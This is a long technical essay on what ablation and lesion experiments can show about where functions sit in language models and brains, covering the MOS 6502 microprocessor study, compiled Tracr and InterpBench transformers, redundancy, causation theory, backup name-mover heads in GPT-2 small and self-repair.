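Differences in difficulty can't easily explain this. If physical reasoning were the most fragile ability, its accuracy would fall most whichever neurons were removed, but accuracy in each domain fell most when that domain's neurons were removed. The models also started with similar accuracy in every domain, between 81% and 85%. Every ablation removes the same proportion of neurons, so the ablations serve as controls for one another. They are stronger controls than removing random neurons because all the removed neurons are important for some task.

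The choice of replacement is more worrying. Replacing a neuron's values with those from a matched input leaves in place whatever the two versions of a problem have in common, so arithmetic could survive because the ablation didn't remove anything it needed. Han and colleagues largely answer this objection by reporting similar results with mean and zero ablation. But they scored neurons only at the last position before the answer, so the method could easily miss mechanisms that several domains share at earlier words.

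The domains are also less separate than the word "modular" suggests. The researchers measured overlap as the number of neurons important to both tasks divided by the number important to either. It averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. For sets of equal size, that means two tasks from the same domain shared about 23% of their important neurons, and two from different domains shared about 6%. Random sets would share about 0.1%. So arithmetic and social reasoning share far more neurons than expected by chance, and any two arithmetic tasks may still differ in most of theirs.

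Van Orden's charge of circularity partly applies here, because the researchers assigned tasks to domains in advance, and many of the tasks have never been tested on people in a brain scanner. But they reported all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, and an automatic grouping based only on shared neurons largely reproduced their four domains. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else. That counts against the idea that the grouping just reflects vocabulary, since GPT-2 can represent the meanings of the words.

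The ablations support two of the five claims, dependence and specialization, and their support for specialization is unusually strong. They don't identify an operation or establish exclusivity. Most of the accuracy on social tasks remained without the chosen neurons, so other neurons must be able to support much of it.

Comparisons of circuits give mixed evidence for a dissociation. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle compared circuits for formal tasks, such as grammar, with circuits for functional ones, such as reasoning. When they counted shared parts, they found no clear dissociation and no single region for all the language tasks. But when they tested whether one task's circuit could do another task without the rest of the model, they found some evidence of a division between formal and functional tasks.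 These results needn't conflict, because two circuits could share many parts and still each be enough for only one kind of task. The second test supports a limited form of specialization, but it doesn't show that the model needs either kind of circuit, which would have to be tested by ablation.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy a word's meaning, a distinction similar to the two routes in human reading. Its experiments mean-ablated increasing numbers of each kind of head in four models, then tested the models on copying lists of words, translating them, and finding synonyms and antonyms. In the two Llama models, the tasks dissociated roughly as the theory predicts. With the token-copying heads ablated, both models could still translate and find synonyms and antonyms, although Llama-2-7b was not good at synonyms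 even before ablation. In OLMo-2-7b, however, ablating the meaning-copying heads also impaired the copying of nonsense tokens, and in Pythia-6.9b, ablating the token-copying heads also impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms.

The paper does not firmly explain the Pythia result, but it notes that Pythia trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models trained on at least 2 trillion, and that the two kinds of copying may not have fully separated. The ablations support specialization in the Llama models. The exceptions show that a double dissociation in one model does not guarantee the same division in another, even one of similar size and design.

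Even a convincing deficit can be hard to assign to particular heads. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble the speech of people with a given type of aphasia, as judged by a classifier. The researchers ran the search separately on two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. The sets for the same type of aphasia shared more heads than chance would predict. But in all seven cases with shared heads, removing only those heads failed to produce the aphasia on either task, and removing only the unshared heads failed too. The experiment supports a dependence claim about each whole set of heads, but gives no reason to locate the impaired ability in the shared ones.

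## Testing lesion inference on a microprocessor and other systems with known workings

Specialists still disagree about what Leborgne's lesion showed, partly because nobody can look up the right answer. A machine's designers know what each part does, so a researcher can lesion the machine, draw the conclusions a neurologist would draw, and check them against the design. If a conclusion is false, the inference behind it isn't valid in general. A true conclusion is less informative, because the inference may work only in machines of that kind. Chater and Ganis tested double dissociations this way on a simple electrical system, and a later, much larger test used a microprocessor.

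### Lesioning the MOS 6502

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502 processor. The 6502 and its close variant, the 6507, ran the Apple I and the Atari Video Game System. Another team had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring of its 3,510 transistors. Each transistor acts as a switch that connects two wires when the voltage on a third is high. The reconstruction was accurate enough to run commercial games in simulation.

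Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, and then started each game. If the system never drew the first frame, they counted that behaviour as lost. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so each behaviour they tested was only the game's start-up.

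| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

The effect of removing any of the 186 transistors in the second row resembles the selective deficits that neurologists see. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from this that there might be "a Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple functions that any program might use, such as those of a full adder.

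A full adder adds one binary digit from each of two numbers, plus any carry from the place before, and passes its own carry to the next place. The chip links such adders to add eight-digit binary numbers. Suppose a stuck transistor loses the carry out of the fourth place, which is worth 16. The chip still gets 7 for 3 + 4, but it now gets 2 for 9 + 9. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs this carry before its first frame, only Donkey Kong fails. A fourth game might need the carry too, and Pitfall might need it a second after the test ends.

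Donkey Kong depends on this transistor, since the game can't start without it, but the transistor isn't specialized for Donkey Kong because it serves any sum that needs the carry. In a preprint with the same title, Jonas and Kording (2016) wrote that one might think such transistors "uniquely responsible" for a game. The published version has "uniquely necessary", which is closer to what a lesion can establish, though still only for the three games tested.

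Forcing a transistor on is also a choice of replacement value, and any single value can mislead. A transistor that is normally on whenever it matters will seem dispensable, even if forcing it off would stop every game. A transistor stuck on can also connect two wires that should be separate, disturbing circuits unrelated to its function. Some of the 1,565 apparently harmless lesions may therefore have seemed harmless because the transistors were forced on rather than off, and others because the test stopped at the first frame.

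The study's other methods also produced results that looked like brain data but explained little. Grouping transistors by their wiring yielded several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, but the five that Jonas and Kording plotted had no direct role in setting brightness. Larger groups of transistors were strongly coordinated even though pairs were barely correlated. Activity averaged over patches of the chip showed rhythms that were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's, correctly showed that the instruction decoder affects the status bits, but in Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the other registers. Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six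 components revealed the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but did not show how the chip processes information.

### Objections and replies

A game is a program stored in memory. The chip runs every program the same way: it fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next one. Asking which transistors are for Donkey Kong is therefore like asking which part of a record player is for jazz. No method could have given a good answer, so the problem may have been the question rather than the use of lesions.

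Jonas and Kording reply that neuroscientists are in much the same position. Even the simple behaviours neuroscientists study usually involve attention, several senses and other cognitive processes, and may involve more kinds of computation than a game's start-up. Jonas and Kording agree that the lesions would have been more informative if the behaviour had isolated one function, but say it is extremely difficult or impossible to find a behaviour that needs only one aspect of the brain. This is a good reply for tasks such as maze running. It is less convincing for pairs of tasks that differ in one respect, such as reading "mint" and reading "pint", because a neuropsychologist can subtract what the two have in common. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in too many ways for this subtraction to isolate one function.

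Single transistors may also be too small to compare with the parts destroyed in brains. A logic gate contains several transistors, whereas a stroke destroys whole regions and an ablation usually removes at least a neuron. Jonas and Kording answer that single neurons do matter in simple animals such as the worm *C. elegans*. They accept that destroying something larger, such as the entire graphics chip, might roughly separate one function from another, but they deny that this would amount to understanding. They regard locating a function, at any scale, as only a first step.

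That may be right about understanding, but it doesn't answer someone who wanted only the location. Jonas and Kording didn't lesion whole registers or the whole arithmetic unit, so their study leaves open whether lesions of the right size would have found them. The right size is hard to know, though. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that an engineer can describe a chip module by module and then combine the descriptions, but that nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules the same way.

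The third objection is that a chip differs too much from a brain. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, and it does one thing at a time with identical, perfectly reliable parts. Brains evolved, work in parallel and can reorganize after damage. Jonas and Kording agree that we should be sceptical about generalizing from one to the other. But they argue that most of the differences make the chip easier to study, since it has far fewer modules and the experimenter can record or change anything. They therefore see little reason to expect methods that fail on a simple processor to work on a brain.

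In one important respect, the chip is harder than a brain to study with lesions, which weakens this argument. The chip uses the same adder for every program, while a brain may give different tasks to different tissue. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that functional specialization in a large mammalian brain far exceeds that in the processor, so a method that relies on specialization could fail on the chip and succeed on the brain. The study still refutes the general rule that a selective loss reveals a specialized part, since one counterexample from any machine is enough, but it doesn't estimate how often the rule fails in patients.

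### Behaviours that could locate an adder

Jonas and Kording thought lesions would have been far more meaningful if they could have controlled exactly which code the processor was executing. Very short programs might have been enough. Suppose one program puts a number in the X register, a small store inside the chip, and copies it back to memory. A second does the same with the Y register. A third adds two numbers, and a fourth compares them digit by digit with the logical operation AND, which involves no carrying. From the design, we should expect results like these:

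| Lesion | Copy through X | Copy through Y | Add | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A part of the decoder that every instruction uses | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| One digit of register X stuck | fails | works | works | works |
| Carry out of the fourth place lost | works | works | fails for some numbers | works |

A matching lesion of register Y would complete a double dissociation. This double dissociation would be a reliable guide to location because the programs are so alike that little except the register could explain the difference.

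The choice of test numbers also matters, because if a digit of X is stuck at 0, any number with a 0 in that place comes back unchanged. Testing both 0 and 255, which are all zeros and all ones in binary, would catch a digit stuck at either value. For the adder, an investigator could try all 65,536 pairs of eight-digit binary numbers. With the carry lost, about 47% of the sums would be wrong, each exactly 16 too low. Unlike a count of failed games, that pattern supports a claim about the operation.

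But only someone who knows about binary numbers and carrying would think of running these tests or recognize the pattern. Jonas and Kording similarly say that they could have searched for adders if they had known that a microprocessor has them. As with Gregory's radio, the lesion becomes informative once the investigator has a model to test.

Researchers who study language models can give the model any input, so they can at least come close to running the short programs. But they usually don't know which operations to look for, and can't check their answer. Some have therefore built transformers that contain an algorithm chosen in advance.

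### Transformers compiled from programs

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed to match what transformers can do. Instructions that work on one position at a time become MLP layers, and instructions that gather information from other positions become attention heads.

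One of their programs calculates, at each character of a text, what fraction of the characters so far are "x". Given "xacx", an MLP layer first marks each "x" with 1 and everything else with 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. One of the residual stream's 14 dimensions holds the mark, another holds the answer and the other 12 hold the input. The compiled model has two attention layers and two MLP layers, but the first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing.

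This gives us an answer key for ablations. A method is wrong if it assigns the task to either idle layer or misses either of the working ones. (The tiny transformer on which Miller and colleagues found that zero ablation and resampling disagreed performed the same task.)

Compiled models can also show that behaviour alone may not identify the mechanism. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two Tracr programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One uses a single joint rule, and the other combines two separate checks, "the previous letter is a" and "this letter is b". Both models gave the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters, so telling them apart on those sequences requires inspecting or intervening on their internals.

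Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on a compiled model as "a minimum bar". Their compiler gives each variable its own direction in the residual stream and reserves it across all layers, whereas trained models probably pack many variables into overlapping directions. Compiled models also have no final normalization, and their attention heads either select a position or ignore it. These models can't represent computations that make one word somewhat more probable than another, and most of the heads in the name task perform such computations.

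A method might succeed on compiled models by exploiting their tidiness. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to read a compiled model's weights and write out the original program. It reproduced the program exactly for more than 30% of the test models, and over 70% of its programs did the same job as the originals. The method would probably not do as well on GPT-2 small, whose weights were learned rather than compiled.

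Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by using ordinary training to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The model that counts "x" worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A second model, which sorts numbers, also kept nearly perfect accuracy when compressed, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's. It seemed to represent the target position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for each position. The known description of how the model worked was then no longer exactly right, although the compression had not changed the other weights.

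### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found a way to train fresh weights without losing the answer key. They start with a compiled model and a new, untrained transformer, and assign each working part of the first to a part of the second. Training then has three aims:

1. The new model should give the right answers.
2. If the researchers replace a part's output with its value from another input, in both models at once, the new model should give the same altered answer as the compiled one.
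3. If they replace the output of a part with no assigned role, the answer shouldn't change.

Earlier work had used only the first two aims. Models trained that way could pass both tests even when unassigned parts contributed to the output, so the supposedly known circuit was partly wrong. The third aim is meant to prevent this. The collection has 86 models, of which 85 are based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task.

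Gupta and colleagues ablated every head and MLP layer in their 16 main models, one at a time, and recorded how often the output changed. In each cell below, the first figure is for the median part inside the circuit and the second is for the most influential part outside it.

| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far | 100% / 9% | 76% / 9% | 84% / 43% |
| Fraction of opening tokens minus fraction of closing ones | 86% / 0% | 67% / 0% | 93% / 100% |
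| Detecting spam from keywords | 100% / 0% | 22% / 0% | 0% / 10% |

Resampling and mean ablation generally picked out the right parts. Across all 16 models, neither method changed more than 9% of outputs when applied to a part outside the circuit. In 11 of the models, resampling any part of the circuit changed the output on every trial. Zero ablation was much less reliable. In six models, zeroing some part outside the circuit changed at least 10% of outputs. In the spam model, it gave the reverse of the correct result, since removing the parts that do the computation had no effect and removing an idle part did some damage.

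The success of resampling is weak evidence, because training penalized any part outside the circuit that affected the output under exactly that kind of ablation. Mean ablation is a fairer test because training did not use it. The failures of zero ablation are ambiguous, because training allows an outside part to write a constant, like the imaginary head that always writes about 10. Whether the effect of removing that part counts as an error depends on whether a part that supplies a constant belongs to the circuit. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely true, but also cite the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

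In a model that simply copies its input, ablating one part of the known circuit had no measurable effect, even with the better methods (resampling and mean ablation). A researcher who didn't already know the circuit would have left that part out.

The usual way to check a proposed circuit is to ablate everything outside it, but the true circuits often did badly on this test. When the output of every outside part was replaced with its mean, the copying model's accuracy fell to 63%. The average across the 14 tasks with discrete answers was about 86%. The model that calculates the fraction of "x" scored 0% because nearly all its answers moved by more than the permitted 0.05. It scored 84% when Gupta and colleagues allowed an error of 0.25, but that is a large error for a fraction. Replacing so many outputs at once can itself disrupt a network, so a low score is poor evidence that a circuit is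 wrong.

### Automatic searches on known circuits

Researchers rarely ablate parts one by one and judge the effects by eye. A common alternative, ACDC, works backwards from the output, ablating each connection and discarding it if the effect falls below a threshold. Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with four other methods by how well each separated true connections from false ones. One of the four learns a mask that switches off parts unnecessary for the task, and another does the same for connections. The other two estimate the effects of ablation from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes.

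ACDC beat the mask over parts, although the two had performed about equally in earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand. It also beat the simpler gradient method by a wide margin, scoring higher in about 91% of random pairings of the two methods' scores. The better gradient method, which averages over a series of intermediate inputs, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

This is encouraging for ablation, but the ranking may partly reflect how the models were trained. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their models had very small gradients, probably because they had trained the models until every intervention test was passed. That would put any gradient-based method at a disadvantage. *MIB*, which includes ordinary pretrained models as well as synthetic ones, found that gradient-based attribution and learned masks did best. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several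 checks on each circuit because the choice of ablation alone can reverse the ranking of search methods.

Searches are also less successful when they are checked against an answer that people worked out. According to Makou and colleagues, no combination of method and measure finds all the heads that Wang and colleagues identified for the name task, and different combinations find different subsets. We can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to the methods, because Wang and colleagues' list may itself be incomplete.

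### Resemblance to ordinary models

Gupta and colleagues checked in two ways whether their models resemble transformers trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. In one layer, the KL divergence between their model's weight distribution and the ordinary model's was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled model, so their model was much closer. They also ran ACDC on each kind of model, ablated whatever it rejected at a range of thresholds, and recorded the accuracy. Over five tasks, the accuracy of their models correlated at 0.80 with that of the ordinary models, compared with 0.57 for the compiled models. ACDC generally found circuits harder to recover in the trained models than in the compiled ones, so good scores on compiled models probably overstate how well it works.

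Both checks compare small models that do one thing. A language model performs many tasks with the same weights, and none of these tests shows how well an ablation method works in that case. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) comes closer to this case by distilling algorithms into pretrained language models. Another approach is to train models that are easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) builds on work in which training forces most weights to zero and the remaining weights form compact circuits. These circuits are more natural than compiled ones, but the model learned its algorithm in training, so there is no known correct answer to check them against.

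The name task allows one direct comparison between a known circuit and an ordinary model. In the small model that Gupta and colleagues trained for it, resampling a part of the circuit changed between 48% and 100% of the outputs, and resampling any other part changed at most 0.1%. They then applied the same measure to GPT-2 small. Parts of Wang and colleagues' circuit changed the output only 2.8% of the time on average, against 0.9% for parts outside it, and some outside parts mattered more than some inside. (They left out the first MLP layer, which changed the output 99.9% of the time but which Wang and colleagues hadn't studied.)

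Some of the difference comes from the size of the parts, since each step of the circuit fills a whole layer in the small model but may be only one head in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues' circuit may also be incomplete. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the computation in GPT-2 small may be more spread out or more redundant, in which case a researcher could remove a part that contributes to the computation and see almost no change.

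## Reading an ablation that changes nothing: redundancy and backup parts

An OR gate is the simplest circuit in which removing a working part can leave the output unchanged. It has two inputs, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. Suppose both are 1 in the intact system, and removing an input sets it to 0.

| Removed | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
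| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who removes one part at a time never tests the case in the last row, and may well conclude that neither input matters. The second row shows only that the output doesn't depend on A while B is working. A may still contribute to the output in the intact system. If it does, the result counts against a claim that the function is located exclusively in A, because the rest of the system can produce the output without it.

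An ablation may change nothing because other parts compensate or because the removed part is useless. Two simpler explanations need to be ruled out first. The replacement value may be almost the same as the part's normal output, or the score may be too coarse to show the loss.

### Four kinds of redundancy

Engineers usually take redundancy to mean several copies of the same part. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article about the immune system, contrasts a boat that has two engines with one that has sails and oars, which differ in structure and use but can each move the boat. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, call the second arrangement degeneracy, defined as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. They argue that it is found throughout biology. In the genetic code, for example,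 several different triplets of DNA letters can specify the same amino acid.

Degeneracy can also mean that different individuals do the same thing in different ways, which has little to do with lesions. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* illustrates degeneracy with two simulated networks of neurons that have quite different ion channels and synapses but fire in the same rhythm. Each network may have only one way of producing that rhythm, in which case a lesion would stop it. Such differences threaten the universality assumption, but the alternatives must exist within one individual for degeneracy to explain why a lesion has no effect.

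Two more arrangements can hide a part's role. The part may be a backup that does nothing until the main part fails, like a hospital's emergency generator, or it may be one of many parts doing the same job, like a singer in a choir of sixty, so that removing it changes little. The table shows how a researcher could tell the four arrangements apart.

| Arrangement | In the intact system | Remove one part | Remove the other too | Observation that identifies it |
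|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | both contribute | no change | behaviour fails | the parts respond alike to every input |
| Different parts, same output | both contribute | no change on this task | behaviour fails | on some other input, only one of them works |
| Dormant backup | only the main part contributes | no change | behaviour fails | the backup's contribution rises when the main part goes |
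| Many small contributions | all contribute | slight loss | another slight loss | losses mount steadily as more parts go |

We cannot distinguish the first three arrangements by behaviour alone, so we also have to record what each part contributes, before and after the removal and on more than one kind of input. A real part can fit two descriptions at once. A backup may be a copy of the main part, or it may work quite differently.

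Removing one of two duplicate parts still has a visible effect if their outputs are simply added. If each adds 1 to a logit, removing either one lowers the logit by 1. The effect disappears only if some later part stops responding once it has enough input. Suppose two neurons each send 8 to a third, which subtracts 4 from the total and applies the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1. The third neuron outputs 0.99999 with both working, 0.98 with one, and 0.02 with neither.

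A dormant backup can be impossible to recognize in the intact system, even with several measurements. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove this with a small construction. Let *q* be 1 when the main part is present and 0 when it is gone, let *b* be the activity of the backup, and let the output be

$$q + (1 - q)\,b$$

While *q* is 1, the term with *b* is zero, so neither ablating the backup nor slightly increasing its activity changes the output. The same is true of an irrelevant part with the same activity. When *q* is 0, the output equals *b* and depends only on the backup.

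### Causes that make no difference

Philosophers encountered this problem before interpretability researchers did. In 1973 David Lewis proposed that an event E causally depends on an event C when E would occur if C occurred and would not occur if C did not. An ablation tests the second half of that condition. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers have adopted this view of causation without enough attention to where it fails.

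Lewis's test fails in cases of overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient for the effect. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by Lewis's test the breaking depended on neither throw. The test also fails in cases of preemption, where one sufficient cause acts before another can. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle and Billy's hits nothing. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, even though her throw is the one that broke it. The OR gate with both inputs on is a case of overdetermination, and a main part with a dormant backup is a case of preemption.

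Lewis accepted that a cause can fail this test, so he also counted C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences leads from C to E. Mueller illustrates a problem with such chains using an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. Each link holds, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. A head in a network could resemble the boulder if it favours a wrong answer and also triggers a later head that corrects the mistake. Ablating the first head would then change nothing, even though no other part can do its job.

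The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that lets us intervene on other variables at the same time. Let *a* be the value that *A* actually has and *y* the actual output. Roughly, *A* = *a* is a cause of *y* if we can find another value *a′*, and a set *W* of other variables to force to some values *w*, such that

$$Y(\text{do}(A = a',\, W = w)) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad Y(\text{do}(A = a,\, W = w)) = y$$

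The second condition must still hold if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.

In the OR gate, we can let *W* be B and force it to 0. The output is then 1 with A and 0 without it, so A is a cause, and so is B by the same reasoning. (Halpern later proposed a version that allows us to hold other variables only at their actual values. It counts A and B together as the cause, and each of them as part of it.)

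When Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's rock never hits the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw makes a difference only if we stop Suzy's rock in mid-air. The bottle then breaks only because his rock hits it, which didn't actually happen. If we restore the fact that his rock doesn't hit, the bottle stays whole and the second condition fails, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

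This agrees with most people's judgement of the rocks, but *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes an example in which the account's line between overdetermination and preemption falls in a questionable place.

Interpretability researchers already intervene in this way when they measure a direct effect, because they freeze every other part at its intact value, which keeps any backup from responding. In the last version of the toy network, ablating part A had no total effect but a direct effect of −2. Measuring direct effects can therefore reveal a part that has preempted a backup, but not overdetermination in the OR gate, where freezing B at 1 keeps the output at 1 whatever happens to A. The researcher has to remove B as well, and Halpern and Pearl's definition gives no method for finding B among thousands of candidates.

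Mueller classifies the backup heads in language models as cases of preemption, and writes that simple ablation would find the preempting part but miss the backup. It is doubtful that ablation would find the preempting part, because it does so only when the backup compensates incompletely. In Mueller's own example, removing Suzy's throw changes nothing because the bottle still breaks.

Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that contributions in a network usually add up, so ablation can detect each one. But he argues that even a few missed redundant parts could matter, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and researchers would then keep missing the same kinds.

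One of his remedies is to vary the inputs. A neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms might both help the model predict country names, and they would look interchangeable until tested on text with only one kind of term. He also recommends activating a part where it is normally inactive, as well as removing it where it is active. That would reveal a dormant backup, but showing what a part can do is weaker evidence than seeing it contribute in a normal run.

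### Compensation in brains and genes

Lashley found that rats' performance in a complex maze depended on how much cortex they had lost and hardly at all on which part, and he called this "mass action". Many small contributions spread over the cortex would explain the result, but so would degeneracy, since a rat can find its way by sight, smell or touch. A small lesion might remove one of these senses and leave the others, while a large lesion removes several. Walter Hunter raised this objection in 1930. Varying the size of the lesion can't distinguish between the two explanations, but depriving rats of one sense at a time could help.

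Months after a stroke, patients who have recovered can look as if the damaged region had never mattered. Fischer-Baum and Campana describe second strokes, which are the closest neurology comes to removing a main part and then its backup. From these we can tell that the other side of the brain had taken over, but not when it became able to.

Geneticists often delete a gene and find nothing visibly wrong with the organism. *Degeneracy* summarizes large-scale deletion studies and attributes less of this robustness to pure redundancy, such as duplicate genes, than to "distributed robustness", in which the rest of the system absorbs the loss without containing a copy of the missing part. The contribution of degeneracy is unknown.

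The method of removal matters for genes, as it did for Otchy and colleagues' rats and finches. In 2015 Rossi and colleagues reported that zebrafish with a disabled *egfl7* gene had nearly normal blood vessels, while fish in which they had only blocked the gene's product had severe defects. Related genes had become more active in the fish with the disabled gene but not in the others.

The fish compensated by altering the activity of their genes, and a brain can compensate by strengthening or rewiring its connections over weeks and months. An ablated language model can compensate only during the rest of a single run. A null result is therefore more informative in a network than in a recovered patient, because if another part takes over when we ablate a head, the connections that allowed this were already in the intact model.

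### Name movers and their backups

The standard case in language models is still indirect object identification, which Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small in 2022. The task is to supply the missing name in text such as "John gave a drink to", where that name is the indirect object of the verb. They built their sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names, and proposed that the model follows three steps: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

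Their circuit for this contains 26 attention heads. Some of them, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. Four later heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) away from "John" and so towards "Mary". The name movers copy the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked this by calculating what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

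They then mean-ablated all three name movers at once, expecting to uncover any copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they measured direct effects again in the ablated model, other heads were now promoting the correct name. They labelled eight of these backup name movers. That number is somewhat arbitrary, because they excluded heads that already had another role in the circuit and heads whose effect was below 2%.

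Four of the eight behave much like the name movers, and two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both. Of the last two, one attends mainly to the first "John" and the other to the second. Degeneracy therefore describes the eight better than duplication does, at least as a group.

Gong and colleagues repeated the removal with zero ablation, on sentences from a single template. The margin between the two names fell 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. They also measured how much each group of heads added directly to the margin before and after the ablation.

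| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

(The heads' contributions don't add up to the full margin because other parts of the model contribute too.)

The name movers' direct contribution was nine times the loss that followed their removal. The eight backups supplied only about half of the compensation, and the rest came from heads that nobody had labelled as backups. Part of the reason, which Wang and colleagues had seen, is that heads 10.7 and 11.10 push against the right name in the intact model but pushed less hard after the ablation. Head 10.7 even began to favour the right name, going from −0.77 to 0.39. Some of the change may also come from the final normalization, because Gong and colleagues used its value in each run instead of holding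 it fixed. Normalization can't explain all of the change, since dividing by a different positive number can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one.

To test whether the backups' response had preserved the behaviour, they removed the name movers again and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the backups is the same kind of intervention as holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, and the further drop supports the view that the name movers were causes of the model's answer all along.

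The backups were not fully dormant, however. They contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their response grew gradually as Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in steps. Removing groups of heads together gives a similar picture:

| Removed | Sum of losses when removed one at a time | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
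| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating the backups reduces the margin slightly more than ablating the name movers, so the backups look slightly more important. The first row also shows no sign of redundancy, since ablating the three name movers together reduces the margin by about the sum of their separate effects. The redundancy appears only when both groups are ablated together, which reduces the margin by nearly twice the sum of the two groups' separate effects. About half of the original margin still remains, so these eleven heads aren't the only ones that can favour the right name.

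The usual test of a circuit can miss backups too. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit, without the backups or the two opposing heads, by ablating everything else. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. But when they removed the name movers from both, only the full model kept working. They therefore proposed a completeness test, which requires a circuit and the full model to respond alike whenever the same heads are removed from both. Their full circuit did well when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found a gap between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was still missing something.

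Attention patterns in the intact model offer one clue to which heads are backups. Gong and colleagues found that, at the end of the sentence, the eight backup heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Their proof that a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part covers activity, sensitivity to small changes and the effect of a single ablation, but not where a head attends. A researcher who already knows how name movers attend could therefore suspect these heads before removing anything.

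These results support the claim that head 9.9 contributes to the function and count against the claim that it is the only part that does. They support only a weak dependence on the head, since performance drops little without it as long as the backups remain.

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small developed backups because it was trained with dropout, but left open whether other models develop them too. A year later, McGrath and colleagues found one attention layer compensating for the loss of another in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for this kind of compensation.

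## Measuring self-repair in language models

McGrath and colleagues measured every layer's direct effect before and after ablating an attention layer, which let them see another attention layer compensate for it. The same measurements show how much of the loss the model makes up and which of its parts are responsible.

### From direct effects to a repair score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the intact model on a text. Record the logit of the right next token and each part's direct effect on that logit.
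2. Ablate one part and run the model again, letting later parts respond. Record the new logit and the new direct effects.
3. Take the change in the logit and subtract the change in the ablated part's own direct effect. The result is the self-repair.
4. Compare each later part's direct effect in the two runs to see where the self-repair came from.

In symbols, with DE for direct effect,

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{ablated}} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} \Delta\text{DE} + \sum_{\text{later MLPs}} \Delta\text{DE} + \text{normalization}$$

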